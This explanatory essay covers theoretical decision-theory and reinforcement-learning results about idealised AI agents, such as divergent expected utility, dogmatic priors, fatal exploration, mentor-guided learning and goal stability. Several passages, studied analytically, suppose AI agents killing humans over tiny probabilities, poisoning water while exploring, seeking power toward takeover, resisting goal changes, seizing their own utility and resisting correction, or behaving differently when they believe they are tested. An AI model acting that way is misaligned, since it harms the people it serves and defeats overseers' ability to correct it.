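Suppose the water agent is thinking of drilling a borehole and doesn't know how much water it will find. It considers an endless list of hypotheses. Hypothesis n has probability 1/2^n and predicts a yield of 3^n litres, so the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to 3 litres, 1/4 to 9 litres, 1/8 to 27 litres, and so on. The expected yield is:

(1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 9) + (1/8 × 27) + ... = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + ...

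Each term is 1.5 times the one before it, so the sum grows without limit. It is about 170 litres after ten hypotheses, nearly 10,000 after twenty and about 1.9 billion after fifty, although the fiftieth hypothesis has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. If the yields were 1.5^n, the terms would shrink and the sum would be exactly 3 litres. Unlimited payoffs cause this problem only when they grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink.

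If only one action had an infinite expected yield, the agent could simply take it. But suppose it can drill in the north or in the south, and not in both. The northern borehole yields 3^n litres if n is odd and nothing if n is even, while the southern one does the reverse. Both have infinite expected yields, and infinity minus infinity has no defined value. The agent might try to add up the differences instead, one hypothesis at a time:

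| Hypotheses counted | Expected yield of north minus south (litres) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 2.63 |
| 4 | −2.44 |
| 5 | 5.16 |
| 6 | −6.23 |

The north is ahead after every odd hypothesis and the south after every even one. More computing makes the swings wider.

### De Blanc's theorems

For a broad class of agents, even a sensible prior can't avoid such awkward numbers, as the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The paper considers an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the answers it has seen so far. These probabilities may shrink along the list of programs that compute the rules, but each must stay above a positive limit that a computer could calculate for that program.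 Solomonoff priors, such as AIXI's, meet this condition. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every input it hasn't yet tried fails to converge, whereas expected utility always converges if the function is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent's utility depends on everything it will ever perceive and must be "computably unbounded from above". This means that for any level of utility, some finite run of perceptions guarantees at least that much, and a program can calculate such guarantees. A water agent that values every litre its meter records over the next 50 years, with no ceiling, meets the condition. Once the meter has recorded a billion litres, the total will be at least a billion whatever happens later. For such an agent,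 the expected utility of every policy (a complete rule for acting) is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, for example because the agent subtracts flood damage without limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof works by finding hypotheses whose payoffs outgrow their shrinking probabilities:

1. List all computer programs in order. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops.
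2. No computable function f stays ahead of B. If one did from some point on, adding a constant c would put it ahead everywhere. But someone could then write a program that finds its own position on the list, m, and prints f(m) + c. B(m) would have to be at least that large, which is a contradiction.
3. Turn each program into a hypothesis that fits all past data and predicts a payoff at least as large as the number the program prints. Because each hypothesis has a computable minimum probability, some computable function stays above 1 ÷ probability.
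4. By step 2, B exceeds that function infinitely often. Each time, there is a hypothesis whose payoff multiplied by its probability is at least 1. Infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't add up to a finite number.

Short programs can print enormous numbers. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^4 is 3 raised to that power, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. If a program needs 100 extra bits to print 3^^4, a prior that halves a program's weight for each bit of length divides its weight by 2^100, which has only 31 digits.

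Experience doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds after any finite history. Suppose one hypothesis agrees with every meter reading so far and predicts 3^^4 litres tomorrow. Bayes' rule moves probability from the hypotheses that mispredicted earlier readings to the rest, so this one becomes more probable.

The theorems don't apply to every ideal agent, and Hutter's AIXI is an exception because he limits the size of each reward. De Blanc also says that the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like caring about how you perceive your family rather than about your family. If an agent cares about water in the world, whether it has a basis for choosing between actions depends on its utility function, though he thinks the argument may extend to some such agents.

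### Infinitarian paralysis

Even an agent that knows exactly what its actions will do may be unable to rank them if the universe is infinite. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) calls this "infinitarian paralysis". The paper discusses moral theories that judge an act by the total good in the world, but the reasoning applies to any agent that judges its actions by a total over the whole universe.

An agent might want as many people as possible, anywhere in the universe, to have safe water. If there are infinitely many planets where people already have it, the total is infinite, and neither supplying another city nor poisoning a city's water changes it. An agent that looks only at the total would therefore find the two actions equally good.

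The problem arises even if the agent thinks the universe is probably finite. If it gives an infinite total a probability of one in a billion, the expected total is infinite whatever it does, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. And if thirsty people count as negative, an infinite universe may contain infinite amounts of both good and bad, which would make the total undefined.

An agent with a local goal mostly avoids this problem, since one city can use only a finite amount of water in 50 years. But an endless future can cause the same problem as endless space. If the city lasts forever and the agent doesn't discount future deliveries, one million litres a day and two million litres a day both add up to infinity.

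The same difficulty affects longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter enormously. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) explains that the case for this view depends on how vast the future could be. But if the future contains infinite value, many of the theories that support longtermism seem to imply that none of our options is better than any other.

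### Pascal's mugging

Vast payoffs can also give an agent a definite ranking that most people would find absurd. In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than 3^^4. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But an agent with a Solomonoff prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and 3^^^^3 has a short description. The agent therefore gives the threat a tiny probability, but one far larger than 1/3^^^^3, so the expected number of deaths is still enormous.

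Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, between a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected happy days. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the calculation. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he puts the chance that the mugger can perform magic for him at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days:

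Keep the wallet: 1 day

Hand it over: 1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 days

Pascal can find no flaw in this. Baumann (2009), in a reply to the dialogue, notes that the mugger names the payoff only after Pascal has named the probability. If Pascal had said one in 10^30, the mugger could have promised 10^32 days. The mugger can therefore promise enough to overcome any probability above zero, unless Pascal may revise it when he hears the offer. Pascal does something like this early in the dialogue, when he says that the mugger is much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100. To be safe against every offer, he would have to assign a promise of m days a probability below 1/m, however large m is.

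Yudkowsky argues that the threat drops out of the agent's decision only if the mugger is exactly as likely to kill the people when the agent pays as when it refuses. If paying makes the deaths less likely by even one part in 10^100, multiplying that difference by 3^^^^3 still gives an unimaginably large number. A reputation for paying would attract more muggers, but this doesn't change the result, because even losing everything the agent owns would be negligible beside the threat.

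An agent that gives in to a mugger still has a clear preference between actions, which can make it much more dangerous than an agent with no preference. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a well-meaning AI that kills all humans now because of a small probability that they would otherwise suffer infinitely. The same agent can fail in both ways. It pays if it considers only the mugger's story, but if it considers every computable story about what might follow from paying or refusing, its sums may diverge and it can't tell which action is better.

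### Remedies and their costs

De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. For example, the water agent's utility could be L ÷ (L + 100), where L is the amount of water in millions of litres. At 100 million litres its utility is 0.5, at 10 billion it is about 0.9901, and it never reaches 1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the expected utility can't exceed 1, so every action has a finite score. If the agent thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger is telling the truth, the mugger can't raise its expected utility by more than that fraction, which is less than an agent with 100 million litres would gain from one more litre.

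The drawback is that an agent near the ceiling cares very little about further success. The agent in this example would rather be sure of 10 billion litres, worth at least 0.99 to it, than take a 99% chance of any larger amount with a 1% chance of nothing, because that gamble is worth less than 0.99. Such caution may be reasonable for water, but it is harder to accept if the agent is saving lives, since the billionth life would count for far less than the first. If designers want every life to count equally, bounding the total would give the agent a different goal.

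A bounded utility function also helps with infinite totals, but only if the agent isn't certain of them. Suppose the agent gives a 70% probability to an infinite universe, where its utility is 1 whatever it does. This possibility adds 0.7 to the expected utility of every action, so the best action depends only on what happens if the universe is finite. If the agent were certain that the universe is infinite, every action would have a utility of 1, and it would still have no preference.

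Discounting gives an endless future a finite value, as it did for the pipeline, but it also makes the distant future nearly worthless. Even with a factor of 0.99 a year, a litre delivered in 1,000 years counts for about 1/23,000 as much as a litre delivered today. Discounting over time also doesn't help when infinitely many people exist now, or when a mugger promises to pay tomorrow.

The agent could also ignore very small probabilities. If it ignores any hypothesis with a probability below one in a billion, at most a billion hypotheses remain, and their finite payoffs add up to a finite number. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled reason to do this, but describes the threshold as somewhat arbitrary. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, so the threshold can't be very high.

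The decision can also depend on how finely the agent divides up what might happen. Suppose a dam has a one-in-10-million chance of failing this year, well above the threshold. If the agent considers separately which of the dam's 1,000 sections might fail first, each possibility has a chance of about one in 10 billion, so the agent would ignore them all and take no account of the dam failing. Risks that the agent ignores individually can also add up. A billion independent risks of one in 2 billion each give a 39% chance of at least one disaster. And a threshold doesn't help with infinitarian paralysis if the agent thinks an infinite universe is quite likely.

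Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that need enormous amounts of computing time or memory, such as a simulation of 3^^^^3 people. He says this would solve the problem but doubts that needing more time or memory makes a hypothesis less likely to be true. An agent that applied this penalty might conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to simulate.

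### Comparing only what an action changes

People usually ignore the parts of the universe they can't affect, and an agent could do the same. Supplying a city with water makes a million people better off and nobody worse off, so it is better than not doing so, even if total value is infinite either way. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that, under many ways of extending theories about total value to infinite worlds, an agent that can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed.

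This seems to be the best answer to infinitarian paralysis in ordinary cases. It matches the natural judgment about the city, and it doesn't require the agent to care less about distant people or about the billionth life. But Tarsney and Wilkinson say that the agent's actions would have infinite effects in some improbable but possible physical scenarios, and that these scenarios create serious unsolved problems.

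*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, a philosophy conference abstract, calls expansionism the leading proposal for comparing infinite outcomes. Roughly, the agent adds up the value inside a sphere in each outcome and lets the sphere grow. One outcome is better if its total is higher in every sphere beyond a certain size. An infinite universe where half the towns have water is therefore better than one where a third do.

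But the two universes could contain the same towns. Infinitely many towns have water and infinitely many don't, so spacing them differently could produce either proportion. Expansionism would then rank one arrangement above the other, even though every town has exactly what it had before. *On infinite ethics* describes this kind of problem as general. Impossibility results show that some otherwise plausible principles must be rejected, and many proposals don't rank the options in a large number of choices.

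Comparing the differences in utility between actions doesn't avoid de Blanc's result either. The hypotheses in his proof give the same utility whatever the agent does, so they would cancel out. But for each of them there is a computable hypothesis that gives that utility only if the agent drills in the north, and another that gives it only if the agent drills in the south. His argument applies to both sets, so the advantages of drilling in the north add up to infinity, as do those of drilling in the south, and the difference between them is undefined.

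### Would an agent with no ranking do nothing?

If an agent can't rank its options, expected utility gives it no reason to stay idle. Doing nothing is also a policy, and under de Blanc's conditions its expected utility is infinite or undefined, like that of every other policy. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* mentions two unattractive possibilities for a moral theory, "universal silence" and "universal permissiveness". Undefined sums lead to silence, where the theory gives no verdict on any act. If all totals are equally infinite, the result is permissiveness, where every act is allowed. An agent that finds all actions equally good might turn on the pump, leave it off or poison the water.

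What the agent actually does depends on its fallback rule, the part of its program that takes over when the comparison fails:

| Fallback rule | What the water agent does |
|---|---|
| Keep adding until the sum settles | Never drills, because the sum never settles |
| Stop after a fixed time and use the sum so far | Drills north or south, depending on when it stops |
| Continue with the current plan | Runs yesterday's pumps again |
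| Choose at random | May do anything within its power |
| Ask the operators | Drills where the council tells it to |

Programmers might even choose a fallback without noticing. In the usual format for computer arithmetic, any result above about 1.8 × 10^308 becomes "infinity", which happens in the borehole example when the agent calculates 3^647. Infinity minus infinity becomes "not a number". The test "is north greater than south?" is false if both values are infinite or if either is "not a number", so a program that drills north when the test is true and south otherwise will drill south in either case.

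Inaction could also do harm if an AI already runs important systems. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if a world-controlling AI halted, everything it controlled would stop working too, possibly including brain implants and defences against other AIs.

An agent that people could actually build, though, seems more likely to choose erratically than to halt completely. A physical computer can consider only finitely many hypotheses with finite payoffs, so its sums always have an answer, but improbable hypotheses may determine that answer. With 20 hypotheses about the first borehole, the last five supply 87% of the expected yield, although their combined probability is only about 1 in 34,000. Considering a few more hypotheses could completely change the agent's decision. This is closer to Pascal's mistake than to paralysis. Yudkowsky notes that a person would laugh at the mugger, whereas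 an AI that strictly followed its calculation would have no reason to question it. Current language models don't choose actions by summing over all computable environments, so de Blanc's theorems don't describe them.

Paralysis would weaken the argument for instrumental convergence. If every policy has infinite expected utility, acquiring more power can't raise it. But most remedies would restore the agent's reason to seek power. An agent with bounded utility may still want more reservoirs and computers to make success more certain, and one that compares the differences between policies may want them so that it can supply more cities. Developers who repaired a paralysed agent so that it could do useful work might therefore also make it more likely to attempt a takeover.

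## Could its beliefs stop it from learning, or could learning destroy it?

An agent may rank its actions wrongly because it doesn't know what they do, and often it can only find out by trying them. It may never discover the best action if it tries too few, but the more it tries, the greater the risk that one could destroy it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untested actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no evidence about which is which, so it can only guess, however intelligent it is.

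The takeover model assumes that the agent already knows enough about the world or can learn enough safely. Theorists who drop this assumption usually represent the agent's own goal as a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and ask whether the agent will learn to collect as much reward as it can.

### A belief that the agent never tests

Suppose the water agent has an old well that earns it a reward of 0.1 a day. An untapped aquifer would earn it 0.9 a day. But the agent gives a 95% probability to the hypothesis that drilling into the aquifer would let in seawater and ruin the whole supply, leaving it with a reward of 0 every day from then on. The average daily rewards it expects are:

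Keep the well: 0.1

Drill: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.045

The agent keeps the well and misses out on 0.8 a day. It would drill if it thought the chance of ruin was below about 89%, but the well pays 0.1 whether the aquifer is safe or fatal, so Bayes' rule leaves its estimate at 95% even after 10,000 days. The agent is open-minded in the formal sense, since it gives the truth a 5% chance and would believe it after one successful day of drilling.

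The agent avoids drilling because it thinks the damage would be permanent. If a failed attempt lost only one day's water, the agent could go back to the well the next day. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, failure would then be worth 0.099 on average instead of 0. Drilling would be worth 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.099, or about 0.139, so the agent would drill.

### The dogmatic prior

AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment, can have a belief of this kind about everything it might do. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by changing the programming language used to define AIXI's prior. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language. The language matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but it can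 matter greatly for AIXI, which also has to choose actions.

Leike and Hutter call their example the dogmatic prior. They build it as follows:

1. Take an ordinary prior of AIXI's type, ξ, and any policy π that a computer could follow, such as "always use the well".
2. Define an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.
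3. Choose a small number ε, and make a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

Only the ratio of the weights matters. If ε is 0.05, the agent gives ν a probability of about 95.2% and ξ about 4.8%. The new prior still gives every computable environment some probability, so it meets the formal definition of a universal prior.

By their Theorem 7, if an agent has followed π so far and π's expected average reward from now on is more than ε under ξ, then π's next action is the only optimal one. The proof is a comparison like the one between the well and the aquifer. If ε is 0.05, following π is worth more than 0.05 overall, because its value is the same under ν and ξ. Doing anything else is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, which makes it worth at most 0.048 overall, so the agent follows π.

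The agent also can't correct its beliefs through observation while it follows π, because ν and ξ then make identical predictions. Under the dogmatic prior, even a narrow test bore, which a real water agent might drill first, leads to hell unless π includes it. The agent abandons π only if its prospects under π become so poor that it has almost nothing to lose.

Corollary 8 extends this to the agent's performance. For any computable policy and any margin, however small, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's discounted reward is within that margin of the policy's in every environment. One version of AIXI therefore earns almost exactly the same reward as a program that does nothing. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, although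 tossing a coin would be right half the time.

The construction also works without using ξ as a single environment inside the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives each environment a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from π, then sends the agent to hell. The prior puts much more weight on the twin than on the original environment.

Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter say that the languages behind it should count as unnatural. But it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One possible rule requires that the chosen language can run programs from a standard language with only a short translator, but by their calculation, a dogmatic language with ε at 0.05 needs a translator of at most five bits. Some agents avoid the problem even with such a prior. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred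 by a hell that lasts forever, and a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead does learn to act optimally in certain simple environments where it can recover from every mistake.

An agent with a reasonable prior can also stop exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, explains that a Bayesian agent eventually decides its current policy is good enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this day will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action on the first day is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent explores. If the action still gives no reward on day 100, the chance that it ever will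 falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the rewards start on day 150, the agent will miss them forever, even though stopping was a sensible choice.

### An agent that must try everything

A designer might want a guarantee that the agent won't get stuck like this. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its prospects approach the best possible from its current position. The strong version requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

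Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that such a guarantee can be fatal. Their proof relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which says that in the real environment the agent's prospects do not converge to the maximum reward. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as lower rewards keep coming too. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or lose access to it. Losing access means that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could act to give the event at least a fixed chance of happening.

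The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Let X be a course of action, such as opening every floodgate for ten hours, and let S be a recurring situation, such as heavy rain.

1. Suppose the agent does X in situation S only seven times in its entire existence.
2. Imagine an environment identical to the real one, except that doing X in S an eighth time brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could generate this environment, so the guarantee covers it.
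3. The agent never does X an eighth time, so it can't distinguish the imagined environment from the real one. Whenever S recurs, it could have the maximum reward forever by doing X, and it settles for less. By the No Heaven Assumption, the shortfall doesn't shrink to zero.
4. The agent therefore never becomes optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the guarantee. So it must do X in S infinitely often.

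Now suppose X has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. As the number of attempts grows, its chance of survival approaches zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in the ordinary sense, but an agent that acts in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that it would have to lose most of its abilities to lose them all. They compare this to a mental hospital, where even a pen gives a patient a means of self-harm. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which either are destroyed or stop having regular access to ways of destroying themselves.

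The theorem covers every event, including those that harm people near the agent. If the water agent is asymptotically optimal and the assumption holds, it will eventually poison the city's water or lose the means to do so. It needs no motive beyond checking whether poisoning the water might bring the maximum reward forever.

The guarantee looks even worse because an agent with a ruined water supply and no way to repair it still counts as successful. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out that once an agent is caught in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal.

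The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee that covers every computable environment. Developers don't have to seek this guarantee. An agent without it can decide that some experiments aren't worth the risk, as people do. As a child, one of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

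### How one untested action can be too many

A single experiment can do too much harm even if the agent never tries another. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain and receive a reward of 0, or act and receive a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in familiar situations and that rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar. Even so, if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss.

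Caution can fail too. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 situations, all equally unfamiliar. Acting either gains 1 every time or loses 999 every time, with equal probability, and the agent learns nothing by abstaining. If it acts once to find out, it has a 50% chance of losing 999, and if it never acts, it has a 50% chance of missing out on 1,000, so its expected loss is about 500 either way. The agent can do better when some situations are more familiar than others. Liaw and Plaut designed an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region, and its average loss per turn shrinks to zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution. But the guarantee becomes very weak when it takes many numbers to describe a situation.

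### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes an agent explore whether or not it believes exploring is worthwhile. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by their current probabilities. It acts on that hypothesis for long enough to cover most of the discounted future, then updates its beliefs and picks again.

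This method lets the water agent stop relying on its well. Each time it picks a hypothesis, it has a 5% chance of choosing "the aquifer is safe", and then it drills. The chance that it drills is 64% within 20 picks and 99.4% within 100. Leike and colleagues proved that, in every environment such an agent considers, the expected gap between its expected future reward and the best possible shrinks to zero over time.

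But the agent is just as likely to drill if the aquifer really is fatal. Thompson sampling corrects false fears by making the agent act against its fears, justified or not. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". To show that the agent's average loss per step, compared with a fully informed agent, goes to zero, they had to assume that the agent can always recover most of what it has lost.

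Thompson sampling can be wasteful even without traps. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent would take the certain 0.99, but an agent using Thompson sampling would try about 500 of the other options on average before finding the best one, which gives 0.01 more.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an ideal agent that predicts the value of its actions directly, without a model of its environment, and comes within any chosen margin of optimal. It explores by occasionally choosing an action at random. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof allows a random choice at most once in 10,000 steps. If one of ten available actions is fatal, random choices at this rate would kill the agent after about 100,000 steps on average. Like the earlier guarantees, this one compares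 the agent with the best it could do from its current situation.

### Asking a mentor

An agent could instead leave dangerous experiments to someone who knows better. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the chance that it hands over control falls to zero over time, and its prospects eventually become at least as good as they would be under the mentor.

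The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three agents designed for asymptotic optimality, including one that used Thompson sampling. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. The grid was tiny and the mentor never made a fatal mistake, so the test shows little about how the method would work somewhere as complex as a city.

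Mentee's guarantee also has a gap. It explores as safely as its mentor does, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself. Plaut and colleagues closed this gap under stronger assumptions. Their agent asks for help whenever a situation is too unlike those it has seen, and it assumes that what it learned in one situation mostly carries over to similar ones. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap counts against it. Its average shortfall and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero.

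How quickly this happens depends on how many numbers, n, it takes to describe a situation. By their bound, the average loss after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to:

1 ÷ T^(1/(2n + 2))

After a million steps, this factor is about 0.03 if n is 1 but 0.53 if n is 10. A city's waterworks would need thousands of numbers, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing within any realistic time. The agent might still learn faster than the bound implies, especially if only a few of those numbers matter.

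A mentor seems the best of these remedies where one is available, because the agent can learn about a trap without falling into it. But both guarantees are only relative to the mentor. If no engineer in the city would drill into the aquifer, the agent may never drill either. And an agent far more capable than any human may have no mentor who knows which of its new options are safe.

### Giving up the guarantee

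The remaining option is to accept that the agent may never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues think that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring is reasonable given the alternative. But the agent can then do only as well as its prior allows, and a bad prior can keep it at the well forever.

Good early experience can improve the odds. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, so that the child has fairly accurate beliefs about danger before facing it alone. Developers can train an agent in a simulator, where it can ruin a thousand aquifers without harming a real one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations in the real world. Even so, an agent that has learned from many simulated and historical aquifers is unlikely to start with a baseless 95% fear of drilling.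 The dogmatic prior proves that intelligence alone doesn't rule out such a fear, but it gives little reason to expect one in a well-trained system.

### Could an agent doubt the world too much to act?

Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue includes an AI that comes to suspect it is in a simulation. This doubt is more radical than uncertainty about an aquifer because it concerns everything the agent has observed. But an agent that maximises expected utility can treat it like any other uncertainty.

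Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a simulation where nothing it does makes any difference. This possibility adds the same amount to every action's score, as the infinite universe does for an agent with bounded utility, so the agent can ignore it. If a new pump is expected to deliver 8 million litres more than an old one, allowing for the simulation reduces that difference to 0.8 million litres, but the new pump still scores higher.

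The doubt can change the agent's choice if its actions would have different effects in the simulation. Suppose the agent can take 100 million litres from a reservoir or overdraw it and take 130 million. It suspects that the world is a test, and that the testers will switch it off before it delivers anything if it overdraws. In millions of litres:

| Probability that the world is a test | Take the normal amount | Overdraw | Choice |
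|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 130 | Overdraw |
| 10% | 100 | 117 | Overdraw |
| 30% | 100 | 91 | Normal amount |
| 90% | 100 | 13 | Normal amount |

The agent's choice switches at a probability of about 23%. At every other probability it has a clear preference. The calculation never favours doing nothing, because leaving the pumps off delivers no water in either world.

Doubt removes the preference only in special cases. In one, the agent is certain that its actions make no difference. Leike and Hutter constructed a prior with this effect for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. For each environment, the prior includes versions that secretly swap the agent's actions in every possible pattern, equally weighted. Whatever the agent has seen, "on" is then as likely to mean "off" as "on" at every future step, so every policy has the same expected reward. The construction requires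 a programming language in which every program is longer than the agent's lifetime in steps, and it stops working if the lifetime grows while the language stays the same. Another case is a simulation with unlimited stakes, which can leave expected utilities undefined.

Third, the agent might suspect that the simulation will end if it ever changes its routine. If it gives this a 95% probability, then, as in the well example, it will clearly prefer the same action every day, keep choosing it, and never find out whether it was right.

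## Would its goals stay the same?

An agent's beliefs change as it learns, but the takeover model assumes that its goal stays the same. If the goal changed too, the agent could fail at its original goal while doing well at the new one. For example, the water agent might spend three years building reservoirs, then leave them empty because a rewrite had changed its goal to something other than water.

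Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable agent to prevent changes to its goals. Later work made their argument precise. The argument holds for a perfect reasoner that understands the effects of changing itself, but it is weaker for an agent that makes small mistakes. It may not apply at all to an agent that discovers that the things its goal is about don't exist.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

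*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out the argument using an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Something prompts the AI to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals at that point is how many paperclips each would lead to. Its current goal would usually lead to more, so the AI keeps that goal.

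For the same reason, the water agent would refuse a change that made it value low pumping costs instead of litres delivered. It may predict that its future self would be satisfied with delivering less water, but it compares its options only by litres delivered, so that satisfaction doesn't count.

The agent only has to predict how a change to its goal would affect its later behaviour and score that behaviour by its present goal. It doesn't have to be attached to its goal or believe the goal is good.

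### Three agents and one offer

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves how much depends on those two conditions. It models an agent that can change its policy or its utility function at every step. The agent discounts the future, and its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1.

Let the water agent's daily utility be the share of the maximum possible supply that it delivers. It expects to score 0.8 a day forever, which is worth 80 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. A technician now offers a patch that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens. A patched agent would have no reason to pump, so assume that the pumps would stop. Everitt and colleagues describe three types of agent, which would value the offer differently:

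| Type of agent | How it scores the future | Accept | Refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 100 | 80 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, as if its behaviour won't change | 80 | 80 | Could do either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how the patched agent will behave | 0 | 80 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent, which doesn't need to feel pleasure, accepts the patch because it would then expect a total score of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100, the highest possible. It would also agree to value low pumping costs if it expected to score 0.9 a day by that standard.

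Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1, after which it only needs to stop anyone from changing it back. In the worst case it becomes a "survival agent", whose only goal is to stay in that state, and it could be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, but either way it no longer has the goal of winning at chess. This differs from wireheading, where the agent corrupts the signal it receives but keeps its utility function.

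The ignorant agent has no reason to want the patch or to avoid it. It might accept the patch by chance, or damage its own circuits while doing something else. Agents are typically of this type when their designers assume that actions affect only the outside world, as Hutter does in defining AIXI.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that no later version will do worse than the original would have done, by the original goal. The proof works one step at a time:

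1. Suppose that today's version makes the best possible choices by the original goal.
2. It considers a successor that would choose badly after some observation it might make tomorrow.
3. That observation has a probability above zero, so installing this successor has a lower expected utility than keeping the original policy.
4. Today's version therefore doesn't install it. Tomorrow's version will also make the best possible choices, and the same reasoning applies to the day after.

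A realistic agent can still rewrite itself to run faster, because that doesn't make its choices worse. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) argued earlier that agents would choose not to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard's proof shows only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. That is also true of the ignorant agent, which is equally free to accept or refuse the patch. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

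The result shows that intelligence alone doesn't make a goal stable. A hedonistic agent may predict the consequences of the patch perfectly and still accept it, because of what its designers built it to maximise. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward, can create an incentive to accept such changes if the agent finds a way to modify itself.

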